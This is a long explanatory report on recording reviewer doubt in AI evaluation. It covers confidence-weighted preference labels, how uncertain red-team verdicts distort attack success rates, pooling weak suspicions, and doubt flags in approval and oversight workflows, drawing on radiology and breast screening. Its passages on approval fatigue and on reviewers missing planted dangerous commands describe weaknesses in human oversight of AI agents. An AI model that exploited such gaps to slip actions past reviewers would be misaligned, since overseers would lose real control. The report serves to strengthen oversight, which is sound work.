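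Keeping only confident labels can work well with AI raters. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labeled pairs and a larger one trained on the labels. Training on the 30% of labels with the highest confidence gave 72.3% accuracy on harmlessness data, compared with 67.4% for training on all of them. On helpfulness data, the figures were 70.1% and 66.8%. People's confidence may not sort labels as well, since in Mata's trap problems people were only slightly less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

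A gap that small limits how much filtering can help on the pairs that need it most. Suppose that in 100 pairs the more polished answer has a hidden flaw, and raters wrongly choose it in 70. If they mark doubt on 40% of the wrong choices and 20% of the right ones, dropping the doubtful labels leaves 42 wrong and 24 right. The share of right labels rises from 30% to 36%, so the reward model still learns mostly from errors, and it has a third fewer examples of this kind of flaw. If going against a polished answer makes raters uneasy, the pattern could reverse. With doubt on 20% of the wrong choices and 40% of the right ones, filtering would lower the share of right labels to 24%. Giving doubtful labels less weight instead of dropping them has a smaller effect in the same direction.

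Filtering out raters instead of labels can also change the data substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They had no independent standard of harm, so they couldn't tell how many of those flips were corrections.

### When raters share a bias

If raters share a preference for fluent answers, averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. These methods can't easily remove it either, because they all start from the recorded choice. A soft label normally gives the chosen answer at least 0.5, a grade changes only the size of the preference, and ordering choices by time still favours the answer the rater clicked in each pair.

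Two of the methods could make the bias worse. If all four raters firmly prefer a polished answer with a false citation, the method that did best in Kaufmann and colleagues' test would treat the pair as one of the strongest preferences in the dataset, because the raters agree perfectly. Response times carry a similar risk. Drift measures how much better an answer seems to the rater, so a rater may quickly choose a wrong answer that polish makes attractive. The estimate by Echenique and colleagues would then give that choice extra weight.

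Stated confidence could counteract the bias to some extent, even if raters never choose the right answer. Suppose they always pick the polished answer, but are 90% sure when its citations are sound and 72% sure when one is bad, which are roughly the averages from the Moses experiments. Single-choice labels would be identical in both cases, so the reward model would learn no penalty for a bad citation. With soft labels, which record the raters' confidence, the target gap between the two answers' scores is 2.20 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so the model could learn to subtract about 1.25 from the score of an answer with a bad citation. It would then give an answer with sound citations a 78% chance of being preferred over an equally polished one with a bad citation.

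That result depends on how much doubt the rater still has when submitting the rating. People who kept their wrong answer to a Moses question were initially about 76% confident, compared with 80% for people who were right both times. With those figures, the penalty for a bad citation shrinks to 0.23, and the answer with sound citations has only a 56% chance of winning.

The reward model must also be able to detect a bad citation. If its only input is the text and the title looks plausible, soft labels would slightly lower the reward for polished writing in general without penalising the bad citation itself. If raters were unsure because they knew little about blood-pressure drugs, the model might learn to score medical answers lower, including accurate ones.

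None of these experiments tested whether recorded doubt reduces a shared bias. Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted their training labels and found that moving the grades by one level made almost no difference, while replacing a quarter of the labels at random did no harm on average. Neither change resembles a group of raters who all lean towards the same kind of error. To test this directly, researchers could plant false details in polished answers and collect raters' choices and confidence. They could then train one reward model on the choices alone and another with the confidence included, and compare them on pairs of answers that are identical except for the planted error.

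## What do red-team results lose when reviewers record only a verdict?

Researchers train models on preference labels, but they usually use red-team verdicts to estimate how safe a system is. They calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reviewers counted as successes.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, separate two questions behind each verdict: whether the system did what the attacker asked, and whether its answer could cause harm. In one example, an attacker asks for fake news, and the system replies with a silly headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story isn't true. The system complied, but the headline would fool hardly anyone. A reviewer could be sure of both facts and still be unsure which verdict to give.

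Many studies give reviewers little help in deciding what counts as harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most research now leaves the judging to software, and only 13 of the papers used human annotators. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that most of the red-teamers interviewed trusted human judgement more, but it found no agreed standards for choosing annotators or designing their task.

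Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how mistaken verdicts affect the success rate:

reported rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The hit rate is the share of real failures that reviewers catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that they wrongly count as failures. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both fail on half of the attempts, and the judge gets 80% of its verdicts right on each, but the reported failure rates average 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures with 16% false alarms, and 90% of the second's with 30% false alarms. The second system looks less safe only because the judge calls its responses failures more readily. Similarly, reviewers who approve responses they doubt can make an unchanged system look safer.

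### How far reviewers agree

For an early large study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers rate the success of each of 1,000 attacks from 0 to 4. With the attacker's own rating included, agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. The usual version of this measure treats 3 versus 4 as the same amount of disagreement as 0 versus 4, so part of the first rise reflects the coarser scale.

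Recent studies report higher agreement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) uses the JailbreakQR dataset, in which three people labelled each of 400 responses as a failed, partly successful or successful attack. Their agreement was 0.82 on a similar measure. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which is about AI agents, reports 0.74. Its three annotators all agreed on 165 of 243 items, two of the three agreed on 67, and all three differed on 11. The studies used different material, and JailbreakQR includes refusals, which are often easy to label, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean that people have become better at the task.

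A high average agreement rate can also hide poor agreement on doubtful cases. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses without seeing an automated grader's verdicts. The person agreed with the grader 79% of the time on a sample where its five judgements had been unanimous, but only 56% of the time, no better than chance, where they had split. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses, including an unusually large share on which automated judges had disagreed. After the raters settled their own disagreements, they had a clear label for only 132.

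A small share of doubtful cases can contain most of the failures. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to 1,040 responses, and the evaluators did not all agree on 112 of them. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. One researcher did all the labelling, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false, and may accept an invented one as plausible. The labels don't show for which responses that happened.

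### What the records keep

Some datasets keep more than a verdict. Ganguli and colleagues recorded ratings from 0 to 4. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) store a score on a ten-point scale for each of 11,100 responses, with 5 and 6 reserved for "suspicious" ones. When several people scored the same response, the dataset stores their combined score, which doesn't show whether they disagreed. JailbreakQR settles disagreements by majority vote.

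AURA-Eval records each annotator's labels separately from its final labels. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and gives every rater an ID. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people on a scale from 0 to 100, and found more disagreement about prompts in the middle-to-high range of harm. The participants rated requests to an AI, not its responses. Written comments seem to be rarer. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes harm ratings of AI-generated images that include raters' comments and the time spent on each item, which the researchers used to identify careless raters.

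Researchers can also record reviewers' doubt and then leave it out of their results. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), five annotators checked labels and could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". The rates of agreement between the annotators and the labels exclude the "uncertain" answers, so they cover only the cases that annotators felt able to decide.

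### Three reviewers who are each 35% suspicious

Suppose 10% of the cases a team reviews are real failures. Three reviewers separately read the same response, and each thinks it has a 35% chance of being a failure. Their threshold for recording a failure is 50%, so all three record "safe".

Because a typical case has only a 10% chance of being a failure, each reviewer must have noticed something suspicious. Converting the probabilities to odds (the chance of a failure divided by the chance of no failure) shows how strong that evidence is:

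starting odds = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

each reviewer's odds = 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.538

strength of each reviewer's evidence = 0.538 / 0.111 = 4.85

What each reviewer noticed is therefore 4.85 times as likely to appear in a real failure as in a harmless response. Perhaps one saw that the system carried on after an apparent refusal, another recognised a correct technical detail, and the third found that a link worked. If these clues are independent, meaning that among real failures, and among harmless responses, one clue doesn't make another more likely, the team can multiply them:

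pooled odds = 0.111 × 4.85 × 4.85 × 4.85 = 12.6

pooled probability = 12.6 / 13.6 = 93%

But if all three reacted to the same alarming word in the first line, their reactions count as only one piece of evidence. The odds rise only once, to 0.538, so the probability stays at 35%.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives a simpler example of the same principle. Two experts each see one flip of a coin that could be biased to any degree, and both flips land heads. Each expert alone should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds, but if they combine what they saw, they should put it at three-quarters. If they had watched the same flip, the chance would still be two-thirds. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, model the cases in between, where forecasters share some of their information.

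For reviewers, a formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to panels of AI judges can fill in the middle. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth this many independent judges:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If the reviewers' evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the pooled odds are 0.111 times 4.85 raised to the power of the effective number. The correlation between reviewers' evidence on cases of the same kind, either failures or harmless cases, is *r*.

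| Correlation (*r*) | Effective number of reviewers | Pooled probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 41% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 35% |

The team should reject the response if the correlation is below about 0.58, even though nobody on it would do so alone.

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, so together they were about as informative as two independent judges. Ten human labels were as informative as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16. But the task was to judge how short sentences relate to one another. Kohli also treated the majority answer from the same pool of people as correct, so a mistake that most people made would not count as a mistake. If a fluent response misleads most reviewers in the same way, their correlation could be much higher.

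Someone who sees only the three "safe" verdicts would estimate a 0.8% probability of failure, assuming the reviewers judge independently and each normally catches 60% of real failures and clears 95% of harmless responses. The ratings behind those verdicts imply a probability of 93%.

The 93% also depends on taking the reviewers' ratings at face value. If only 15% of the cases they rate at 35% turn out to be failures, each reviewer's evidence multiplies the odds of failure by 1.59 instead of 4.85, and the pooled probability is 31%. Combining the ratings also makes sense only if the reviewers are unsure about a fact. If three people know what the pizza headline says but can't decide whether a joke counts as harm, the team needs a clearer rule, because combining their ratings adds no information about the headline.

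### Changing the criterion afterwards

Signal detection theory describes what graded ratings preserve. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) applies it to airport security officers. An officer who inspects a bag gets some amount of evidence that it contains a prohibited item. Bags with such items produce more evidence on average, but some harmless bags look suspicious and some dangerous ones look fine. An officer who lowers the criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to flag a bag, will catch more prohibited items but also raise more false alarms.

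In this invented example, reviewers rate 1,000 responses, of which 100 are real failures:

| Reviewer's rating | Real failures | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 10 | 630 |
| Probably safe | 25 | 180 |
| Probably a failure | 30 | 72 |
| Clearly a failure | 35 | 18 |

If the analyst counts only "clearly a failure", the reported failure rate is 5.3%, and the reviewers catch 35% of the real failures. Adding "probably a failure" raises the reported rate to 15.5% and the share caught to 65%. Counting everything except "clearly safe" raises them to 36% and 90%, but it also wrongly counts 30% of the harmless responses as failures.

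As Sterchi and colleagues note, a scale with *k* categories gives an analyst *k* − 1 possible criteria. A yes-or-no verdict gives only the one the reviewer has already chosen. In the example, 25 of the 35 failures that reviewers called safe are among the 205 responses they rated "probably safe". If reviewers had recorded only verdicts, an analyst couldn't separate those responses from the 640 others they called safe.

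Verdicts alone also make it hard to tell a perceptive team from a suspicious one, even when the analyst knows which responses were failures. A common measure of detection ability, *d*′, tries to separate the two by comparing the hit rate with the false-alarm rate. It assumes that the evidence varies equally for dangerous and harmless items, but Sterchi and colleagues found that this assumption was wrong for baggage screening. When 31 officers followed an instruction to be more suspicious, their *d*′ fell as though they had become worse at detection, while a measure that allowed for unequal variation stayed constant. In a second experiment, the researchers used confidence ratings from 124 officers to estimate how unequal the variation was.

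Medical researchers have collected ratings first and chosen the cut-off for a positive result afterward. In *Statistical evaluation of reader variability in assessing the diagnostic performance*, five readers graded 100 images for signs of cancer at the edge of surgically removed tissue. The best cut-off for that set counted an image as positive if most readers had at least "any suspicion". The researchers couldn't have tested that cut-off if they had collected only firm yes-or-no answers.

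The choice of cut-off matters in red-teaming too. When Wan and colleagues had an AI judge score responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if they counted scores of 3 or more, but 1.3% if they counted only 5s. With another AI judge, which scored from 0 to 10, changing the cut-off moved the rate only between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most scores were close to 0 or 10. A scale can record doubt only if reviewers are willing to use the middle of it, and people may not be. The attackers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues mostly rated their own success as 0 or 4, the two ends of the scale.

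### Keeping weaker judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested whether a panel does better with only its most accurate reviewers, using AI judges on four benchmarks of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Before any adjustment, the best three judges did better than the full panel, choosing correctly on 80.3% of one benchmark's pairs compared with 73.9%. Li then calibrated the panels, using labelled examples to adjust their combined probabilities to match how often they were right. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top three or top five judges on all four benchmarks, and better than the top ten on three.

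The paper's explanation is that weak judges can still provide information. A judge who is right 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, once the analyst knows to reverse their verdicts. Disagreement from weaker judges can also show which pairs are difficult.

The calibrated results look suspiciously good, however. On one benchmark, a simple majority vote was right for 70% of pairs, but its loss after calibration was just 0.023, equivalent to giving the right answer a 98% probability on every pair. That is hard to achieve by rescaling a single score. It could happen if the data nearly always coded the better answer the same way, because calibration would then learn the coding instead of how far to trust the judges. Even if the finding holds, it concerns AI judges on benchmark comparisons with known answers. Red teams often lack such answers, and a person who has reviewed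 fifty cases provides little data for calibration.

### The case for a plain verdict

A yes-or-no verdict is quick to give, and an auditor can check it against a written rule. It is harder to say whether a rating of 35% was a mistake. Ratings can also be erratic. Ghafouri and colleagues report that harm ratings differed by up to 100 points between rewordings of the same dangerous request.

Even a confidence rating may not show what the reviewer would have decided under a different criterion. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* points out that analysts usually assume people use the same kind of decision rule for confidence ratings and verdicts. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* warns that radiologists' confidence scores are hard to interpret when they don't correspond to a real clinical decision. Similarly, a reviewer who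 casually enters 35% might have chosen another number if the rating could delay a product's release.

Counting every suspicion would also overstate the number of failures. In the example of 1,000 responses, the lowest threshold for suspicion gives a failure rate of 36% when the true rate is 10%, and three-quarters of the responses it counts are harmless. The automated judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also overcounted failures. People checked 6,642 responses it had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 of them as harmful (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round).

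A movable criterion also lets people pick the result they want. From the same ratings, a developer could report a failure rate of 5.3% and a critic 36%. Teams can prevent this by choosing the criterion for their headline figure before they see the ratings, and by publishing the ratings with it. They can convert ratings into verdicts, as Ganguli and colleagues did, but they can't reverse the conversion. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that analysts often can't correct flawed success rates later without very detailed original logs.

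Asking for a confidence rating could change the verdicts. In the film experiments, people seemed more willing to guess when they could also report low confidence, so a reviewer who can enter 35% confidence might feel more comfortable clicking "safe".

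## How can an oversight review record doubt and act on it?

Suppose Ana, the cautious reviewer of payment code, had a third button beside "approve" and "reject", labelled "approve with a doubt". The button's designer would have to decide when to ask about doubt, what form the answer takes, who sees it and what it triggers. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from medicine and police work, where people have kept such records for much longer.

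### What happens at approval steps now

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Users are much more critical of plans the agent presents for approval, and reject 39% of them.

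Planted errors test reviewers' care better than approval rates do, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start.

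Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. The study recorded only verdicts, so it can't show how many of the other 910 had any doubt.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the article covers both monitoring and control. But it doesn't require anyone to record an overseer's doubts, so a screen with only "approve" and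 "reject" could satisfy it.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so one person's refusal is enough to stop the action. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

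None of these duties applies yet. A recent amendment moved the starting date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products. Companies therefore have at least another year to decide what their oversight screens will record.

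### When to ask

In the film experiments, people who could consult an AI were far more confident than people who couldn't, although the AI was nearly always wrong. Evaluators who are asked about their doubts after seeing the AI's answer may therefore have little doubt left to record.

Police have a similar problem with eyewitnesses. In a 1998 experiment by Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield, people watched a video of a supposed gunman and then picked him out from a set of photographs that didn't include him. The researchers told some of them that they had identified the suspect. Those people later remembered being more certain of their choice when they made it than people who were told nothing. In 2014 the US National Research Council recommended that police write down a witness's confidence, word for word, at the first identification. A 2017 review by John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that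 this first statement is a good guide to accuracy if police run the identification properly, and that confidence expressed later, in court, is a much poorer guide.

A reviewer of AI output can get the same kind of encouragement as a witness, whether from a colleague's approval, passing tests or the AI's own confident explanation. It therefore makes sense to ask reviewers about their doubts before they see any of these. The comparison is loose, though, because a reviewer can often recheck the facts, while a witness has only memory.

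Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's would give the cleanest record. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no diagnosis but impractical for a forty-page report. An easier version would ask for a first reaction after a quick read, before the reviewer opens the AI's explanation or the test results, and again at the final verdict. If doubt fell after the reviewer opened the source, checking it probably resolved the doubt. If doubt fell and the reviewer had opened nothing, they may have explained it away.

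It would also help to ask reviewers about their confidence less often. An agent may request permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and if every request included a confidence question, reviewers would soon answer it as reflexively as they approve the request. People reject plans much more often than single commands. Some of those rejections are probably ordinary requests for changes, but plan review still seems a better time to ask reviewers what worries them.

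### What form the record should take

A probability is the most flexible way to record doubt, because a team can combine several people's probabilities or choose a cut-off later, as with the red-team ratings. Categories such as "probably safe" are easier to use, but the words can mislead. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning* (Kok, Niehorster and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which medical students were right about only 69% of the X-rays they had marked "definitely correct". Whichever scale a team uses, it needs to check how often judgements at each level of confidence turn out to be right.

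Pay can encourage honest probabilities. Suppose a reviewer reports a probability *p* that the work is bad, and later loses money in proportion to (*p* − 1)² if it was bad or *p*² if it was fine. If the reviewer's real suspicion is *q*, the average penalty is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The average loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the reviewer does best by reporting what they think. But the incentive is weak for small doubts. With $10 at stake, a reviewer who is 10% suspicious but reports zero loses an average of only 10 cents, and only in cases where someone later finds out the truth.

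#### Marking the place

If a reviewer records doubt only as a probability, the next person won't know where to look. The best evidence that location matters comes from radiology experiments that gave readers a second look at areas where their eyes had lingered. Van De Luecht and Reed report that this feedback improved performance by 16%, citing a 1987 article and an experiment that Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski published in 1990.

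*Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) describes the 1990 experiment. Radiologists searched chest X-rays for tumours while a device tracked their eyes. A computer then circled every area they had looked at for more than a second, and they looked again. The 16% is the gain on a measure that takes account of both tumours found and false alarms. Compared with a second look without circles, reports of real tumours rose by 20% and false reports fell by 27%. If the circles had only made the radiologists more willing to report tumours, false reports would have risen too. However, the experiment was small, with only three readers according to Van De Luecht and Reed.

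The eye tracking also wasn't essential. In a follow-up that used no gaze data, the researchers circled places that were likely to contain tumours, and performance rose by 21%. They could do this because they already knew where tumours were likely to be. Nobody has a list of likely errors for a new AI answer, so a reviewer's own hesitation may be one of the few available clues.

Krupinski and colleagues then tested why circles help. Five trainee radiologists judged 40 X-rays, half of which contained a faint simulated tumour. The score was the chance of rating an X-ray with a tumour as more suspicious than one without, so guessing would give 50%. The trainees scored 50% when they searched the whole image for 15 seconds, 61% when two lines showed them where to look just before the image flashed up, and 77% when there was also a circle on the image itself. The X-rays without tumours had circles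 too, so a circle didn't reveal whether there was a tumour. But the trainees were worse at detecting tumours outside the circle than inside it.

If this carries over to text, a rater who highlights the odd citation in the blood-pressure case will help the next reviewer more than one who only enters "70%". But the highlight may draw that reviewer's attention away from a worse error two paragraphs later.

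Records of what somebody has already looked at seem much less useful. Drew and Williams (2017, *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*) found in six experiments that showing people where they had looked did not help them search. Peltier and Becker (2017, *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*) also marked the areas people had searched and found no benefit. The equivalent in AI review would be a log confirming that the reviewer opened every file, which would not show which file bothered them.

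Kok and colleagues compared the two kinds of display with 78 medical students. After each of 16 practice X-rays, some students saw everywhere they had looked, some saw where they had lingered, and some saw neither. Neither display improved the students' scores on a later test or their judgement of how well they had done. They took that test without displays, so the study measured what they had learned, whereas the 1990 experiment measured how well radiologists did while they could see the circles. The students rarely used the information about where they had lingered.

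Software could try to infer doubt from behaviour, such as how long a reviewer spends on a piece of information, but it may detect doubt less well in reviewers who go on to approve an error than in those who correct it. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, participants diagnosed cases that came with a suggested diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, they spent longer on the information that pointed to the right diagnosis, but this effect came mainly from participants who went on to reject the suggestion.

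Reviewers could mark doubtful passages themselves, but they should do it as they read. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the places they thought they had looked at. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Reviewers who wait until the end of a long review to report where they hesitated may be equally inaccurate.

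#### Reasons

A written comment such as "this sounds like a trial of something else" shows the next person exactly what to check. But comments take longer, and a team can't average them. A short menu of reasons, such as "looks wrong", "couldn't check", "outside my field" and "the rule is unclear", would be a compromise. Each reason needs a different response. A medical case marked "outside my field" needs a second reviewer with medical training. If the rule is unclear, someone has to clarify it, because rereading the case won't settle what it means.

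### Who sees it

A second reviewer who knows what the first one decided may just copy that decision. In English breast screening, when a first reader has recalled a woman for more tests, second readers who can see that decision are about five percentage points more likely to recall her too. The screening centres weren't assigned at random to show or hide the decision, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

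A marked passage helps the second reviewer find the suspected error, but it also reveals what the first reviewer thought, which could sway their verdict. To avoid this, the second reviewer could read the work and record a verdict before seeing the mark. Mixing in some unflagged cases would stop second reviewers from assuming that everything in the queue is suspect.

### What it triggers

The mildest response is to send the case back to the same person. Wu and Wolfe suggest a message that points out a spot where a radiologist lingered, with the question, "Do you want to reconsider before you move on?" Pointing to a spot matters because in the first experiment by Sirota and colleagues, people who only got the same problems again corrected few of their errors and became more confident in their answers. *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (2024) describes software that instead looks for abnormalities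 missing from the radiologist's report and sends them back with a map of where the radiologist had looked.

In England's breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a third reader or a group arbitrates if they disagree. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed results for 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%, which is fewer than the first reader would have recalled alone. They still found 627 cancers that only the second reader had spotted, out of 7,055 in total. Those 627 cancers tended to be smaller and less aggressive, so some may never have caused harm.

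For AI review, this is a reason to let one person's suspicion send a case to someone who can settle it, rather than letting every doubt block the work. The team can then act on more suspicions without rejecting more good work.

However, checking everything twice takes a lot of work. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, second readers read 99,013 mammograms without knowing the first reader's decision. They recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, about one for every 1,200 second readings.

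Arbitration also depends on the readers disagreeing. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screenings in Norway, after which 911 women developed a cancer that showed up before their next screening. Both readers had cleared 735 of these women (81%). In another 117 cases, at least one reader had been suspicious, but the discussion had dismissed the suspicion. Some of these cancers will have grown after the screening, so not all were misses. But if both readers feel slightly uneasy and still clear the image, there is no disagreement to discuss. A record of doubt could bring some of those cases to discussion, particularly if the team combines weak suspicions, as in the red-team example.

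### A thousand reviews

In this example with invented numbers, reviewers approve 1,000 pieces of AI work, 20 of which contain an error. They flag doubt on 60% of the pieces with errors and 10% of those without, which gives 12 + 98 = 110 flags. About 11% of the flagged pieces contain an error, compared with 2% overall and 0.9% of the unflagged ones. A second review costs $20 and catches three-quarters of the errors in the cases it covers.

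| Cases that get a second review | Second reviews | Errors among them | Errors caught | Total cost | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 110 | 12 | 9 | $2,200 | $244 |
| Chosen at random | 110 | 2.2 | 1.65 | $2,200 | $1,333 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 15 | $20,000 | $1,333 |
| Flagged, with a weaker flag | 204 | 8 | 6 | $4,080 | $680 |

Catching an error by reviewing flagged cases costs less than a fifth as much as catching one by checking at random, but the flag misses eight of the 20 errors. Reviewing the other 890 cases as well would catch six more errors for $17,800, or about $2,970 each. That is worth paying if an error would wipe out a customer's account, but probably not if it would leave a typo in a newsletter. Second reviewers will also reject some good work by mistake. If they reject 5% of sound cases, they will lose about five by reviewing only the flagged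 cases and 49 by reviewing everything.

The 60% and 10% rates may be optimistic. In laboratory studies, people who kept a wrong answer were often only slightly less sure than people who were right. The last row therefore shows a flag that picks up 40% of the bad cases and 20% of the sound ones. This flag requires checking nearly three times as many cases per error caught, but still fewer than choosing cases at random would.

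A team won't know its own rates unless it also checks some unflagged work. A tenth of the 890 unflagged cases would contain less than one error on average, so a team would need about 10,000 approvals to find six errors by checking a tenth of the unflagged ones.

### How a doubt flag can fail

Reviewers may flag too much to protect themselves, since nobody can blame them for an error they flagged. Suppose they start flagging 80% of the bad cases and half of the sound ones. Second reviewers then get 506 cases, of which only 16 contain an error. If they still caught three-quarters of the errors, they would catch 12 instead of nine. But they would be reading about 30 sound cases for every bad one, and the experience of Anthropic's testers suggests that attention can slip under those conditions. If the catch rate fell to 40%, they would catch six or seven errors, fewer than the original nine,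 at a cost of about $1,600 each.

A limit on flags would keep reviewers from flagging everything. They could flag the 10% of cases they feel least sure about. There should be a way to exceed the limit on days when the AI is making unusually many mistakes.

Reviewers can also do the opposite and stop flagging anything. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Reviewers who are required to answer a question about doubt might similarly answer "no doubt" just to dismiss it. Planted errors would reveal this, because a reviewer who approves several without flagging any is either missing them or no longer using the flag.

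Paid raters also have reason to fear that a manager will read their doubts as incompetence. Even with the better flag in the example, 98 of the 110 flagged cases are fine. A manager who counted each of those as a mistake would be punishing raters for using a flag that makes second reviews five times more efficient. Raters who are behind on a quota would need credit for the time a flag takes, and they would have to believe that low confidence won't count against them. Keeping the doubt records out of performance reviews would help, although raters who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may not believe the records will stay separate.

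Finally, asking about doubt may make reviewers more willing to approve work they would otherwise reject. A flag on a payment or deletion should therefore hold the action until somebody has looked at it. Preference labels are less urgent, and a team can measure the effect on them by showing the question on a random half of the cases and comparing approval rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 97% to 98%, the team would need about 3,800 reviews in each half.
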